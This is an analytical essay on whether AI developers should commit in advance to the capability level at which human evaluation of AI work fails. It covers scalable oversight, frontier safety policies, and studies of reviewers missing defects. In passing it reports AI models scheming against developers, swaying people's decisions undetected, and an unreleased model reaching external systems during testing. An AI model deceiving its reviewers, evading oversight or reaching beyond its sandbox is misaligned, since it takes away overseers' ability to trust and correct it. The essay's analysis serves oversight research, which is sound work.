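# Committing in advance to the capability level at which human evaluation of AI fails: objections, replies and alternatives

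## What human evaluation does in AI development, and what it means to name its limit in advance

In human evaluation, people judge whether an AI system's output is correct, safe and in line with what they asked for. Developers use these judgements to shape what the system learns in training, and later to decide whether its work can be used. Both uses assume that evaluators can tell good output from bad. That assumption weakens as systems take on longer and more technical work, and some researchers have proposed that developers state in advance the capability level at which they will stop relying on human evaluation.

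Human oversight is a broader term than human evaluation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Evaluation comes between monitoring and intervening, because a person who cannot judge the system's output has no good grounds for intervening. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of human control", which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

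### Where human judgement enters

The first use of human evaluation is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a system produces several answers to the same request and people mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then uses its scores to train the first system on far more answers than people could rate. The system learns to produce whatever the raters reward. If they tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training pushes the system towards confident wrong answers, and nothing in the procedure detects the mistake.

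For tasks with a checkable result, developers often use an answer key or an automatic grader instead of live ratings. These still depend on people, who write the key, the tests a program must pass or the rubric a grading model applies, and who check enough graded examples to trust the scores. Where no key exists, experts grade by hand, and they can disagree even when the grading is carefully designed. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, the same three expert reviewers scored all 280 runs of a research pipeline against one rubric, without knowing which version of the pipeline had produced which run. Their average agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for work of this kind, but it means the scores were noisy regardless of whether the AI was too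 capable for the reviewers to evaluate.

Staff at AI companies also review the code and research that AI systems produce for internal use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic has also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

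The last role of human evaluation is in approval decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different controls for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protections against misuse during external deployment. Training may also come to require approval. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The people who give approval mostly read summaries of other people's tests and reviews, so weaknesses in those earlier judgements affect the decision.

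### Too hard to judge, too plentiful to read

Human evaluation can fail because the output is too difficult for reviewers to judge, or because there is too much of it for them to read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies both problems, noting that supervision scales badly when an AI agent works outside the reviewer's expertise or acts faster than a person can check. The two problems need different remedies. Suppose a team can properly review 50 code changes a day and its agents produce 500. The team can review a random tenth of the changes and use that sample to estimate how bad the rest are, or it can hire more reviewers. But if nobody on the team could recognise the flaw when they saw it, reading all 500 changes would not reveal it.

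Most early writing on the subject was about the difficulty of evaluating AI. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with OpenAI's superalignment team, compared people overseeing superhuman systems to "first graders trying to supervise people with multiple doctorates". He wrote that RLHF works well on current systems but depends on people understanding what the AI does.

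Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. They quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that output rose while human review comments per line of code fell. This evidence comes from testimony and public repositories, and it shows reduced attention more clearly than missed defects. The order they suggest is still plausible, and the two problems probably make each other worse, because new code built on code that nobody read is harder to judge.

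Reviewers may not notice either problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely between tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise while the agent is still working.

### Scalable oversight and assisted evaluation

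Scalable oversight is the research field that tries to extend human supervision past these limits, and its two standard definitions correspond to the two problems. Amodei and colleagues, in 2016, meant the effective use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues, in 2022, meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Much of the work relies on assisted evaluation, in which the person judging has help from AI tools, such as a model that writes critiques of another model's answer. In debate, two AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling gives parts of the judgement to trained evaluators, each supervised by another, with human judgement at the top. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of a solution as well as its end. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds the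 evidence for debate mainly theoretical and the evidence for process reward models mainly confined to mathematics and code, and considers it premature to rank the methods for agents in real use. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production. Assistance also doesn't always help. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A pair can fall short of the AI and still beat the unaided person, but the finding counts against assuming that a person with a tool is always the best available judge.

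### OpenAI's statement of 2023

OpenAI said publicly quite early that human supervision had a limit. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) states that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" and concludes that techniques such as RLHF will not scale to superintelligence. The company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave it four years to solve the core technical problem, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, using AI to help evaluate tasks that people find hard to judge, and then to run it with large amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement how much smarter AI would have to be before supervision became unreliable, or how anyone would recognise that point.

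*Weak to strong generalization*, a paper from the OpenAI team, used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. A supervisor at the level of GPT-2 got GPT-4 to perform close to the level of GPT-3.5, including on hard problems where the supervisor failed. So a supervisor can sometimes get more out of a stronger system than it could produce itself, though in this case the result fell well short of the stronger system's full ability.

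In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever and Leike both left that week, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen unnamed sources that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that the leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. One source said nobody had settled whether the 20% meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The sources are anonymous, but the pledge itself is ambiguous, since it offers a share of computing power "over the next four years" without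 a schedule, which left OpenAI free to decide what would count as keeping it.

### If-then commitments and the parts of a failure level

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have safeguards Y in place if an AI system reaches capability X, and to delay if they are not. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, works through an example. The trigger, or tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough that the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model has that ability, the developer may release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, since it would involve people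 making real weapons, so developers use easier tests and leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near. The primer lists as an advantage that people who disagree about when the capability will arrive can make the same promise, because those who think it never will expect to pay for little beyond the testing.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published document that sets out dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards those capabilities require. By 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had one. OpenAI and Anthropic bound themselves more tightly by tying particular safeguards to particular capability levels, while Google DeepMind chose safeguards case by case. Anthropic has since revised its policy, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the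 Hugging Face breach*.

The "if" in such policies usually concerns what the AI can do, whereas a commitment about human evaluation concerns what people can still do when evaluating its work. Bodkin and colleagues know of no earlier proposal that makes evidence of human understanding a condition for continuing. The failure level is the stated point at which a developer accepts that human evaluation no longer works for a given kind of output. A usable commitment has to settle six things, shown here with an invented example.

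| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Output covered | Which work the promise applies to | Code that AI systems write for training new models |
| Indicator | The quantity that somebody measures | Share of deliberately planted serious defects that reviewers catch |
| Level | The reading that counts as failure | Below 80% in two tests in a row |
| Who measures | Who runs the test and reports the result | An outside assessor who chooses the defects |
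| What follows | What the developer must then do | Accept no more such code until reviewers pass a new test |
| How it may change | Who can alter the terms, and when | Once a year, with published reasons, never during a test |

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The suggested indicator is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could move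 as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. The proposal thus has an indicator, a consequence and a principle for revision, but enforcement and the role of governments remain open, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek trade report. According to the same report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also describes the model, so somebody would still have to show how it relates to what a human monitor can follow.

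Choosing any indicator runs into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A call centre that pays its staff for short calls will get short calls, partly because staff hang up on customers with difficult problems. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one respondent raised a related doubt, that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk behind it.

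Critics of naming a failure level say that nobody can yet locate the point of failure closely enough for a stated number to mean anything, and that once a number can halt a project, people will try to influence it. They also say that any level written today rests on assumptions about models, reviewers and tools that will soon be wrong. Supporters reply that a developer who has named no limit can always say that its reviewers are coping, even when what remains is what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", in which the appearance of control outlasts actual control.

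## The case for naming a limit: without one, a developer can always say oversight still works

The case for naming a limit depends on human evaluation failing gradually, because everyone would notice a sudden failure without having agreed on a sign beforehand. Anthropic's account of its own work suggests that the failure would be gradual. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the company's history into stages. At first, people wrote the code and documents themselves. Chatbots then supplied short snippets for engineers to paste in, and later agents edited whole files. Agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents, and Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Checking hours of delegated work is much harder than checking a pasted snippet, but none of these steps marks a day on which people lost the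 ability to judge the work.

### How small declines go unrecorded

Supporters of a named level base their argument on this kind of gradual change. With each generation of models, reviewers catch slightly fewer problems. The developer decides whether they still catch enough, and deciding that they don't would delay its own work. It compares the newest result with the previous one, sees a small drop and accepts it. Because no single drop looks like failure, the developer never concludes that oversight has failed, however large the total drop becomes.

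A hypothetical review team catches 90% of serious defects at first, loses three percentage points with each new model, and treats any drop of less than five points as acceptable. The team passes every comparison, yet after ten models it catches only 60%. If the developer had set a minimum of 80% at the start, the team would have fallen below it with the fourth model, when it caught 78%. A five-point tolerance can be reasonable, but here it hides the total decline because the team compares each result only with the previous one.

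If a developer doesn't name a limit in advance, its claim that "our oversight works" becomes unfalsifiable, because no result it might obtain would count against the claim. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds on the claim. If a developer would declare its oversight sound whether or not it was, the ratio is 1 and the declaration doesn't change the odds. If the developer has instead named a test that competent reviewers pass 95% of the time and incompetent ones 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that oversight works by 4.75.

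Some failures are conspicuous, so the claim that nothing would ever count as failure goes too far. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and network access after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing, and that it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. Developers can also stop without an incident. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said no incident had prompted the decision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. The company therefore decides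 for itself both when to stop and when it has done enough.

A narrower version of the argument still holds despite these cases. A developer that hasn't named a capability level will admit that oversight has failed after a visible accident, or when it chooses to. If human reviewers gradually lose the ability to evaluate AI, there may be no visible accident until late.

### The human baseline in Google DeepMind's safety case

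A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month review of that safety case by six reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it.

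Google DeepMind's argument makes two claims. The first is that a scheming AI could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances that it could use to get around restrictions. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, based on the company's tests. The first claim assumes that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind reasoned that, since oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging the company, an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.

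The company labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data, only a short paragraph that they describe as "an intuitive analogy". They also found counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software deployment caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a privileged system made a change without needing stealth, and ordinary controls did not stop it.

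The Knight Capital loss was below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, and both it and the CrowdStrike case were accidents, not sabotage. CrowdStrike still refutes the premise as worded. It also bears directly on human evaluation, because a harmful change got past the checks without anyone trying to hide it.

The reviewers also objected that Google DeepMind never specified what the oversight consisted of in practice. AI systems can work faster than employees and at greater scale, copies of one system can all make the same mistake, and the volume of output may exceed what people can realistically review. People checking AI output also tend to trust automated results too readily and to tire of alerts. A reader of the safety case cannot tell how well the assumed oversight could handle these problems, and the argument would read the same if that oversight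 grew weaker.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid, which comes close to naming a failure level. They note that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make AI products more useful, so the developer will be working to increase abilities whose absence the safety case relies on.

One safety case for one model cannot show how a whole industry reasons. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard that a deployment decision would require. They also praised it for being unusually explicit, in places even about its own weak points. Yet it still left the assumption about human oversight undefended, which suggests that less open developers may be relying on that assumption too.

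### A threshold that Anthropic named, and a judgement it left open

Anthropic has named a number for the acceleration of AI research but none for the quality of human review. Its frontier safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is for the company to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly causing much of the difference.

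In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Because the company had written down a number, an outsider could say how close it was to the threshold, and the company eventually conceded that it had met it. The number did less to settle what should happen next, and Anthropic said that it was "evaluating the implications".

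Anthropic's judgements about its own checks give outsiders much less information. In 2026 the company committed to comparing a representative sample of its training data and rewards with its constitution, the public document that describes how its model Claude should behave. It wanted to catch any that were seriously inconsistent with the constitution "in ways that Claude itself can detect". By October, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and the company no longer ran it routinely. A later run on a sample also flagged nothing.

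Anthropic treated the extra check as redundant, and it may have been, but two checks with the same blind spot would also agree with each other. A check that finds nothing is reassuring only if the company knows how often it catches real faults, and Anthropic's published account does not give that rate. The decision was reasonable on the stated evidence, but it is hard to say what evidence of that kind would have led to a different one.

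Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this sort of difficulty in February, writing that determining that a model had not reached an earlier version of its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had promised not to rely on those assessments alone, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

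### What the developers' policies say about human review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, does not name a capability level at which human evaluation fails. It mentions code review as one measure that would probably form part of an argument against sabotage, without specifying how many defects reviewers must catch. The closest passage is Anthropic's warning that once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might also be good at deception, so analysts should consider that much of their key evidence is suspect. The policy gives no measurement that would show when people can no longer take that evidence at face value.

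In place of fixed safeguards, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained each risk. Anthropic says it cannot yet give details in advance of which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it acknowledges that parties may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of the arrangement in an earlier edition, "They decide what is a good argument." Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements, and an annual third-party audit examines whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

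Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) expresses confidence that the company's present assessment and monitoring methods can support the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is "very low (though not negligible)". The company's prospectus is more cautious, warning in a passage quoted by Zinner that parts of the work may become difficult for "any individual or group of humans to understand and control". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models fully autonomously and safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company is considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. This is a limit of a sort, but it applies only near full autonomy, and where it falls depends on what counts as "meaningful".

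OpenAI sets out its approach in several documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. That provision is aimed at evasion, but a model whose work is too hard for its reviewers doesn't need to evade them. When it published the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and by August it was rewriting its safety rules.

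Its September text on safety cases for training would require documentation. This is compatible with naming a capability level at which human evaluation fails, but the text does not specify one. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November come closer because the first would concern monitoring, but they are still only proposals.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets what the company calls Critical Capability Levels. Barrett and colleagues report that these levels cover misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. Most human evaluation exists to catch mistakes, in which an AI causes harm without anyone intending it. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has identified this risk elsewhere, but that the framework leaves it out.

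### Promises that nobody made in time

Some advocates propose retroactive if-then commitments for developers that could have made commitments earlier but didn't. These developers would act as if they had made sensible promises several years ago, and would now adopt the safeguards those promises required. In the advocates' example, someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI systems have since done those things, or come close. Because nobody specified the right safeguards in 2020, the advocates want a pause until safety researchers agree on what is needed and developers have put it in place. They think the appearance of danger is reason enough to stop, so a developer could not avoid pausing by pointing to doubt about whether a system meets the condition.

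Asking what warning sign people would have named in the past helps show how far standards have moved. In July 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that people would not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. If asked then for a sign that human evaluation was failing, someone might plausibly have said that AI would write most of the code and some researchers would barely look at it. Developers' reports and staff now describe something close to that, and nobody has treated it as the point of failure.

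Hindsight weakens the method, though. Anyone who invents a promise for 2020 knows what has happened since. They can choose a condition that AI has already met, and a developer can choose a promise that it has kept. Real commitments from the period show that early thresholds can also be too cautious. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated an AI's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced that trigger to a checkpoint for further evaluation, because it had decided that the ability, at the levels first considered, did not require the stricter safeguards. The change could be a sound correction or a lowering of standards. Because the original text exists, critics can see exactly what changed and argue about the reasons, which they could not do with a promise invented afterwards.

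### Whether a voluntary statement would mean anything

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. A sceptic can say that a failure level a company sets for itself is cheap talk, and can point to recent broken or abandoned commitments. OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team anything close to the computing power it had promised, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate.

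Practice can fall short of a recommendation even within a single announcement. In his post of 30 November, Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, though according to The Straits Times he said the period might grow.

Critics and companies both tend to argue from conduct on this question. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its creation of a weaker compliance document with no binding provisions on internal deployments. Amodei replied with his own list, including delaying a model and filtering biology requests aggressively. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the items on Amodei's list as decisions that involved substantial sacrifice. By that standard, the credibility of a failure level depends on what the developer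 gives up when it reaches that level, so a level with no consequence has little credibility.

Anthropic's share prospectus illustrates how a developer's statements can still have consequences, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal liability. In the first version, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and eight days after that it declared that its threshold had been met. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The sharpest admissions appeared where a false statement would have carried the most legal risk, although other explanations are possible, since the evidence was also changing.

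Governments could impose that kind of consequence directly. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Rules based only on what AI can do would not automatically cover what reviewers can no longer judge, so legislators would still need someone to propose the capability level at which human evaluation fails. They could use a developer's voluntary statement as a draft.

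### A limit that doubles as a licence

A named level could also make a developer less careful. Suppose a developer would have become worried when its reviewers' detection rate fell to 88%. If it has published 80% as the point of failure, it can answer any concern at 88% by saying the limit is still some way off. Staff who want to slow down then have to argue against an official number. The developer may also apply the number to other kinds of work, such as using a level chosen for routine code to justify relying on human review of safety research.

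Something similar already happens with thresholds for AI capability. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. According to Barrett and colleagues, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro says that if a model stays under an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. The company thus takes reassurance about untested models from an earlier model's result. The buffer between the two levels may be wide enough to justify this, but it is the inference that the licence objection predicts.

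Careful drafting can remove part of the problem. A commitment can state that reaching the level is enough to require a halt, and that staying above it proves nothing by itself. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause when its policy does not require it, and it used that freedom in its delay until January. But a developer that is free to pause is not obliged to, and under commercial pressure it may not.

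Graduated requirements would help more. In the invented example, a fall to 88% could require a second reviewer and a fall to 85% an outside check, with the halt still at 80%. The developer would then face new obligations before reaching the limit and could not treat everything short of it as equally safe. Anthropic suggests, for its automated research threshold, that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

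### Requiring proof that oversight works

Some critics would drop the failure level and require the developer to show, before each important decision, that its oversight is still good enough. A developer that never measured its reviewers would then have to stop, whereas under a commitment to stop if reviewers' scores fall to 80%, it could carry on. This approach also partly avoids the licence problem, because a score above a set level doesn't automatically give the developer permission to proceed.

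Proposals are moving in this direction. OpenAI's text on safety cases would require documentation before further training. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's plan would require companies to assess the risks to alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or deploy it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run tests, and regulators could block training or deployment if they judged the risks unacceptable.

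Anthropic already arranges part of its own reasoning in this way. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's analysis of threats is sufficient. An outsider can challenge each claim separately. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review may well catch errors that people miss, but its value again depends on somebody being able to judge Claude's work.

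A demonstration that oversight works still needs a pass mark. If the developer must show that reviewers catch "enough" serious defects, someone has to decide how many that is, and a developer free to decide afterwards can accept 78% as readily as it once accepted 90%. Writing "at least 80%" into the requirement prevents this by restoring a named failure level. The two approaches therefore work better together, because the duty to demonstrate deals with missing measurements and the named level keeps the standard from being lowered. Google DeepMind's safety case took the form of a demonstration, but its premise about human oversight still went without evidence until outsiders examined it.

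Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on a single round of outside review, with little help from the developer and no further exchange of arguments. They leave open whether reviews could be faster. If they can't, a developer that builds new models every few months would be relying on safety arguments that outsiders had not finished checking.

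## Defining failure before choosing a level

A minimum score of 80% means little until a developer has decided what its reviewers must be able to do. "Human evaluation fails" can mean that experts could not judge an output even with unlimited time, that they cannot judge it in the time they have, or that they confidently misjudge it. These conditions can begin years apart, so a developer and its critics could accept the same statement and later disagree about whether it had come true.

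### Unlimited time, available time and false confidence

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a condition it calls incomprehensibility, in which people have full access to an AI's reasoning but cannot follow it, even with more time, because it uses mental operations that human minds cannot perform. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers the opposite case, an overseer who knows everything the system knows and therefore understands the reasons for its outputs. Even this overseer could approve something harmful. For example, if an AI designs a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties, understanding the AI's reasons would not reveal the danger.

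If a commitment is triggered when experts fail even with unlimited time, nobody can test whether that point has been reached, since an expert who fails after a month might have succeeded after a year. The trigger would also come late if, as Bodkin and colleagues expect, reviewers are first overwhelmed by the volume of work. Suppose an expert needs two days to check a code change properly and the schedule allows 20 minutes. The developer then accepts code that nobody has properly checked, but the commitment isn't triggered because experts could still evaluate the code in principle.

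Failure within the available time is easier to test, because a developer can give reviewers the 20 minutes they normally get and count what they miss. But the test has to match ordinary working conditions. Otherwise, a team could pass by giving reviewers an afternoon for each change and then go back to 20 minutes.

False confidence is harder to correct by allowing more time. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, participants used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Some of its code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the provided checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, and participants moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied. They failed to fix the silent defect in 43 of 71 attempts, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes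 on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it. Many seem to have stopped because they thought they had finished, so a longer deadline alone might have changed little. The participants were mostly intermediate programmers working alone, and specialist reviewers may do better.

A model can also mislead reviewers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites Google DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

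Confidence matters because reviewers who know they cannot judge something can ask for help. Suppose two teams each reject 60 of 100 defective changes. One refers another 35 to a specialist and accepts five, while the other accepts the remaining 40. Both get the same score if only rejections are counted, although the second team accepts eight times as many defects. A commitment should therefore record referrals separately, provided someone can resolve them. The most practical definition of failure is that reviewers working under normal conditions accept too many defective outputs without raising a doubt.

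### With or without AI assistance

The argument for testing people with their usual AI tools is that they will use those tools in their work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) compares such tools to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly, the low-level code close to what a processor runs. Few people would say programmers have lost control of their software because they cannot read assembly. If reviewers catch 90% of defects with a good tool but only 50% without it, a limit based on the unaided score might stop work that the team can evaluate well with the tool.

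"Assisted" covers very different conditions, though. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people checking factual claims in AI output. An AI assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A developer could change its reviewers' score by changing what the assistant displays, so a commitment has to name the tool and require a new test when the tool changes.

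Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for checking people's understanding without live assistance. They want to know whether a person can still reason when help is missing, late or in dispute, and they don't object to tools in everyday work. They are most concerned when the assistant and the system under review come from the same developer, or are the same model. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case describes a circular dependence in which AI helps to write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI. People may score very well with an assistant until it misses something, and their unaided score gives some idea of what they would then notice.

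A developer can use both tests. It can use assisted performance to decide whether it may accept the work, and set a lower minimum for unaided performance to check whether people could catch the tool's own failures.

### One general level or one for each domain

Reviewers can meet a minimum on average while failing almost completely on one kind of work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed the silent defect in 75% of attempts at a billing task, 8% of attempts at a task called Conflicts, and 39% of attempts overall. They would have passed a general minimum of 35% despite their result on Conflicts. The percentages for individual tasks are rough because each task had only about a dozen attempts. But all the tasks were short Python functions, and the spread could be wider between less similar kinds of work, such as interface code and safety research.

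A single level does have advantages. Outsiders can understand it, and the developer cannot escape a strict limit by classifying a risky change as routine. Each extra domain also needs its own test, with enough cases to give a consistent result, and a developer with 40 domains might test most of them badly.

Separate levels are still better because the causes of failure differ between domains. Gaube and colleagues write that catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them and how well the available interventions work. An overseer who is good at spotting crashes may be poor at spotting a data leak that makes a test result look better than it is. A few broad domains, defined by the kind of defect as well as the subject, would keep the testing manageable. To remove the reward for inventing new categories, the commitment can treat any output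 outside the tested domains as work people cannot yet evaluate. Reviewers already struggle in some areas, so only some domains would start below their limit.

### The AI's capability or the reviewers' performance

Thresholds are usually based on the AI's capability. Their advantage is that a developer can measure capability before its staff rely on a new model, which leaves time to prepare. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers set their safety buffers in months or in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that accounts for improvements in methods.

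The same document explains why developers find it hard to tell whether a model has reached such a threshold. The threshold may be abstract, a full test may be unethical or too expensive, and nobody can run evaluations constantly. Human evaluation adds another difficulty because whether people can judge an AI's work depends on their own skill as well as the AI's capability. In *Looks Fine to Me*, all the programmers faced the same set of seeded defects, but beginners fixed 17% of the silent ones, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, but the pattern is what one would expect. One company's reviewers might therefore be able to judge a model's work when another's could not.

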